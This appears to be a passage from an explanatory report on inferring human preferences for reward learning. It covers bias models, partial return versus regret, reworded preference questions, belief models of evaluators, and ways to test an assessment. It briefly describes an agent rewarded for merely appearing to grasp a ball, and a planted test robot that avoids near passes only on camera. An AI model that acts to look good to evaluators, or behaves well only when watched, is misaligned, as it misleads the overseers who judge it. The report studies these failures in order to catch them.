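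Shah and colleagues found in simulations that learning how a person plans could work better than assuming the wrong bias. But their method needed a neural network to imitate the planning, and the network's inaccuracy outweighed the benefit. They recommend combining learning with what psychologists already know about biases.

Skalse and Abate also studied how wrong an assessor's assumptions about a person's behaviour can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. If the assessor uses the usual model of a noisy but sensible person, the inferred reward still leads to the right best policy as long as the person takes the best actions more often than any others. Recovering the full ranking of policies requires the model to be right about everything except how noisy the person is. A model that assumes perfect behaviour tolerates no error. An assessor should therefore allow for mistakes,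 and trust the inferred reward more for finding the best policy than for comparing poor ones.

### Judging the reward or the decision

Even a careful person may compare two clips by a rule the assessor didn't expect. Most methods assume that people compare partial returns, meaning the reward collected during each clip. People may instead compare regret, or how far each clip falls short of the best available behaviour. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, define the two as

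partial return = Σ r_t

regret = Σ (V*(s_t) - Q*(s_t, a_t))

Here r_t is the reward at step t, V*(s_t) is the best return available from state s_t, and Q*(s_t, a_t) is the best return available after choosing action a_t in that state. If nothing depends on chance, the regret of a clip is the best return from its start, minus the partial return, minus the best return from its end.

The two rules can give opposite answers. Suppose the delivery robot can take a six-minute route with one near pass or a 12-minute detour with none. Under the person's weights, the returns are -10 for the route and -12 for the detour. The person watches two clips of two minutes each. In clip 1 the robot drives the wrong way down an empty dead-end street, and in clip 2 it follows the six-minute route and has the near pass.

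| | Clip 1 | Clip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | -2 | -6 |
| Best return afterwards | -12 | -4 |
| Regret | -10 + 2 + 12 = 4 | -10 + 6 + 4 = 0 |

Someone who compares partial returns prefers clip 1, and someone who compares regret prefers clip 2. Under the usual choice model, each would choose their preferred clip 98% of the time. If the person chooses clip 2 and the assessor assumes partial return, the assessor will infer a badly wrong reward. Both clips last two minutes, so only the near pass could explain the choice, and the assessor would conclude that the person likes near passes.

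People seem closer to the second rule. According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, an earlier study by Knox and colleagues found that regret fitted human choices better than partial return and led to better-aligned rewards. Partial return remains popular partly because it is simpler to use. A learner that uses regret has to re-estimate the best returns whenever its reward changes.

### Changing the answers to fit the model

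Instead of finding a better model of people, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people fit the model. They first taught participants the rewards in a simulated delivery game, so they knew the reward behind every choice. They then changed how they asked for preferences in one of three ways:

- They displayed each clip's partial return or regret next to it.
- They taught people to calculate one of the two and to choose by it.
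- They replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with a question about "better immediate outcomes" or "better decision-making".

In follow-up experiments, the researchers trained people on the delivery game and tested them on a new spaceship game. They also tried reworded questions in a game with an element of chance. The table compares each group with people who didn't get the training or the reworded questions.

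| Change | Intended rule | People in each group | Did choices fit the rule better? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figures on display | Partial return | 39 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| | Regret | 43 and 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, same game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| | Regret | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, new game | Partial return | 10 and 10 | Yes | Yes |
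| | Regret | 10 and 10 | No | Yes |
| New wording | Partial return | 9 and 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| | Regret | 9 and 9 | Not significantly | Yes |
| New wording, game of chance | Regret | 10 and 10 | Not significantly | Mixed |

Displaying the figures worked, but nobody could do this when a person's true reward is hidden, because the figures come from that reward. Training worked within the same game. In the new game, partial-return training still had an effect but regret training did not. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that calculating regret and then learning a second game exhausted people, who reported more trouble concentrating. Regret training also had less room to improve people's answers, because untrained people in the new game already fitted the regret rule better than trained people fitted the partial-return rule.

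The last column is less reliable than the one before it because the researchers judged its results by eye from graphs. They conclude that all the training led to better-aligned rewards, but their summary of the results contradicts this for partial-return training in the same game. The rewards also improved after regret training in the new game, although people's choices had not moved towards regret, so something else must explain that improvement.

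Wording can also have unintended effects. In the game of chance, the researchers asked another group, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They wanted people to consider what each path earned and where it ended. The group's choices shifted significantly towards regret, with no significant shift towards the intended rule.

One objection is that such methods shape the answers they are supposed to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues reply that they change only how people turn their reward into choices, not the reward itself. That is credible in their experiments, where everyone had learned the same points system. With a real customer, nobody could check whether the training had changed what the customer wanted. The researchers also suggest treating preferences as survey answers, and cite evidence that annotators sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will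 shape a learning system.

No wording is neutral, though. "Which path do you prefer?" leaves each person to choose a rule, so the assessor has to guess which one they chose. A precise question is better if it doesn't suggest an answer. A lesson on partial return that uses near passes worth -4 could teach people that near passes are worth -4, so the examples should come from an unrelated task. The assessor should also leave some people untrained and infer each group's weights using the rule that fits its choices. Similar weights would suggest that the training changed only how people answered.

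### Rewarding what looks good

Other errors arise because people cannot see everything an agent does. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand had to grasp a ball. Evaluators watched on video and sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball. Training on such approval rewards the agent for appearing to grasp the ball. Lang and Forré propose treating the approval as a judgment of what people believed they saw. If the assessor knows that an evaluator believed the hand had grasped the ball, the assessor can correctly infer from the approval that the evaluator likes grasping.

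They call a description of such beliefs a human belief model. It specifies the features a person cares about, the true amount of each feature in every trajectory, the amounts the person believes they saw, and any known restrictions on the weights. If λ(T) contains the true amounts for trajectory T, ε(o) contains the amounts the person believes are present after seeing observation o, and w contains the weights, then

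true return = λ(T)·w

person's rating = ε(o)·w

Suppose a customer follows deliveries on a map that shows the time and any spills but not near passes. They rate routes A, B and C at -6, -10 and -15, so A comes first. An assessor who takes the ratings at face value will infer a near-pass weight of 0. An assessor with the right belief model will see that any weight fits, because the ratings contain no information about near passes.

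Now the customer watches a full video of the eight-minute route D, notices both of its near passes and rates it -16. Since -8 + 2w = -16, the near-pass weight must be -4. The assessor can calculate that A has a true return of -18, although the customer still rates it -6. The first assessor would also see from the extra video that something was wrong, because route A implies a weight of 0 and route D a weight of -4.

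Lang and Forré prove that this kind of correction works if each trajectory's feature amounts are a weighted sum of the amounts the person believed they saw in the observations. The ratings then determine every true return. The condition is also necessary if the weights can take any values. In their example, an evaluator misses a vulnerability in computer code, so a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits the ratings as well as the true reward does. Adding a piece of code whose vulnerability the evaluator notices removes the ambiguity, even though the evaluator still misses the first one.

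It is hard to know what people believe, but Lang and Forré show that a more flexible model of those beliefs can replace the true one if it can represent every combination of returns and ratings that the true one can. Such a model leaves at least as much ambiguity about the returns as the true one, but if it leaves none, the assessor can still infer the right returns. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large AI models, but leave testing to future work. Their main theory also assumes that people can give exact numerical ratings.

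For a delivery robot, the assessor can ask, "How many near passes did you see?" and compare the answer with the robot's log. A difference may mean that the person missed a near pass or that they define the term differently. Replaying the disputed moment should show which.

### Checks an assessor can run

An easy first check is to repeat some questions later, with the options in a different order. Matching answers on 82% of repeats suggest, by the formula given earlier for two annotators, that each answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Even a perfectly aligned robot would then agree with only about 90% of the person's answers. Repeats reveal only inconsistent errors, so they won't expose the mistakes of someone who never notices near passes and gives the same wrong answer each time.

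Comparing question formats can reveal some of the consistent errors. The assessor could estimate the near-pass weight from choices, from demonstrations, and from asking how many extra minutes the person would accept to avoid one near pass. If choices and demonstrations both give -4 but the direct question gives -1, the person may have misunderstood the question. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two sources of data reduces the ambiguity if each reveals something the other does not. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities within a single environment, so a new environment may help more than a new format.

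People also answer more reliably in some formats than in others. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work on how reliability varies between comparisons, demonstrations and corrections, and with the annotator's expertise. The assessor should therefore include repeated items in every format before treating a disagreement between formats as meaningful.

New tasks are a stricter test if the assessor writes down a prediction before asking. For example, the earlier choice between three extra minutes and one near pass distinguishes a near-pass weight of -4 from one of -2. The new tasks should also change how moves work, such as by making the ramp icy, because rewards that fit the old data equally well can then predict different choices.

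An assessor can also control what happens to the person. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated users who repeatedly choose among options and learn from successes and failures. If a user mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time appears to work 70% of the time. The user then behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option does work 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only their choices can never tell the two apart.

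Confirmation bias, where people dismiss failures of an option they already trust, is easier to expose. The observer makes a trusted option fail many times in a row and checks whether the user keeps choosing it, as an unbiased user would not. Biechy and colleagues prove that a limited number of failures is enough if the user was confident in the option beforehand. The test can fail when the user misreads a fixed share of outcomes regardless of their beliefs. With a real customer, the failures should happen in a simulation.

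The assessment needs testing too. The assessor can secretly include robots with known faults, such as one that ignores near passes and another that avoids them only when it is on camera. If a faulty robot passes the assessment, the assessment cannot be relied on to detect that fault in other robots. Even if it catches all ten of ten planted robots, its miss rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. If it catches all 30 of 30, the limit falls to about 10%. These figures apply only to the kinds of fault the assessor thought of. The assessor can also include a robot that the customer steers by remote control with a full view of the street. An assessment that fails this robot is probably too strict.

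Finally, the assessor should report results under several plausible models of the person. *Human irrationality* (2021) found that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour, but that with a correct model of their biases, their mistakes provide extra information.

| Model of the person | What the choice implies about a near pass | Person's regret if the robot takes route A |
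|---|---|---|
| Compares partial returns and saw the near pass | The person likes it | 0 |
| Compares regret and saw the near pass | It is no worse than ten extra minutes | 0 to 26 |
| Compares regret and missed the near pass | Nothing | 0 or more, with no upper limit |

The 12-minute detour sets the ten-minute limit. If a near pass were any worse than that, skipping the detour would be a bigger mistake than driving into the dead end. An assessor who reported only the first row would approve a robot whose route has a true regret of 8. More choices between clips could narrow the second row, but the assessor should also ask what the person saw and how they decided, because the answers could rule out whole rows.
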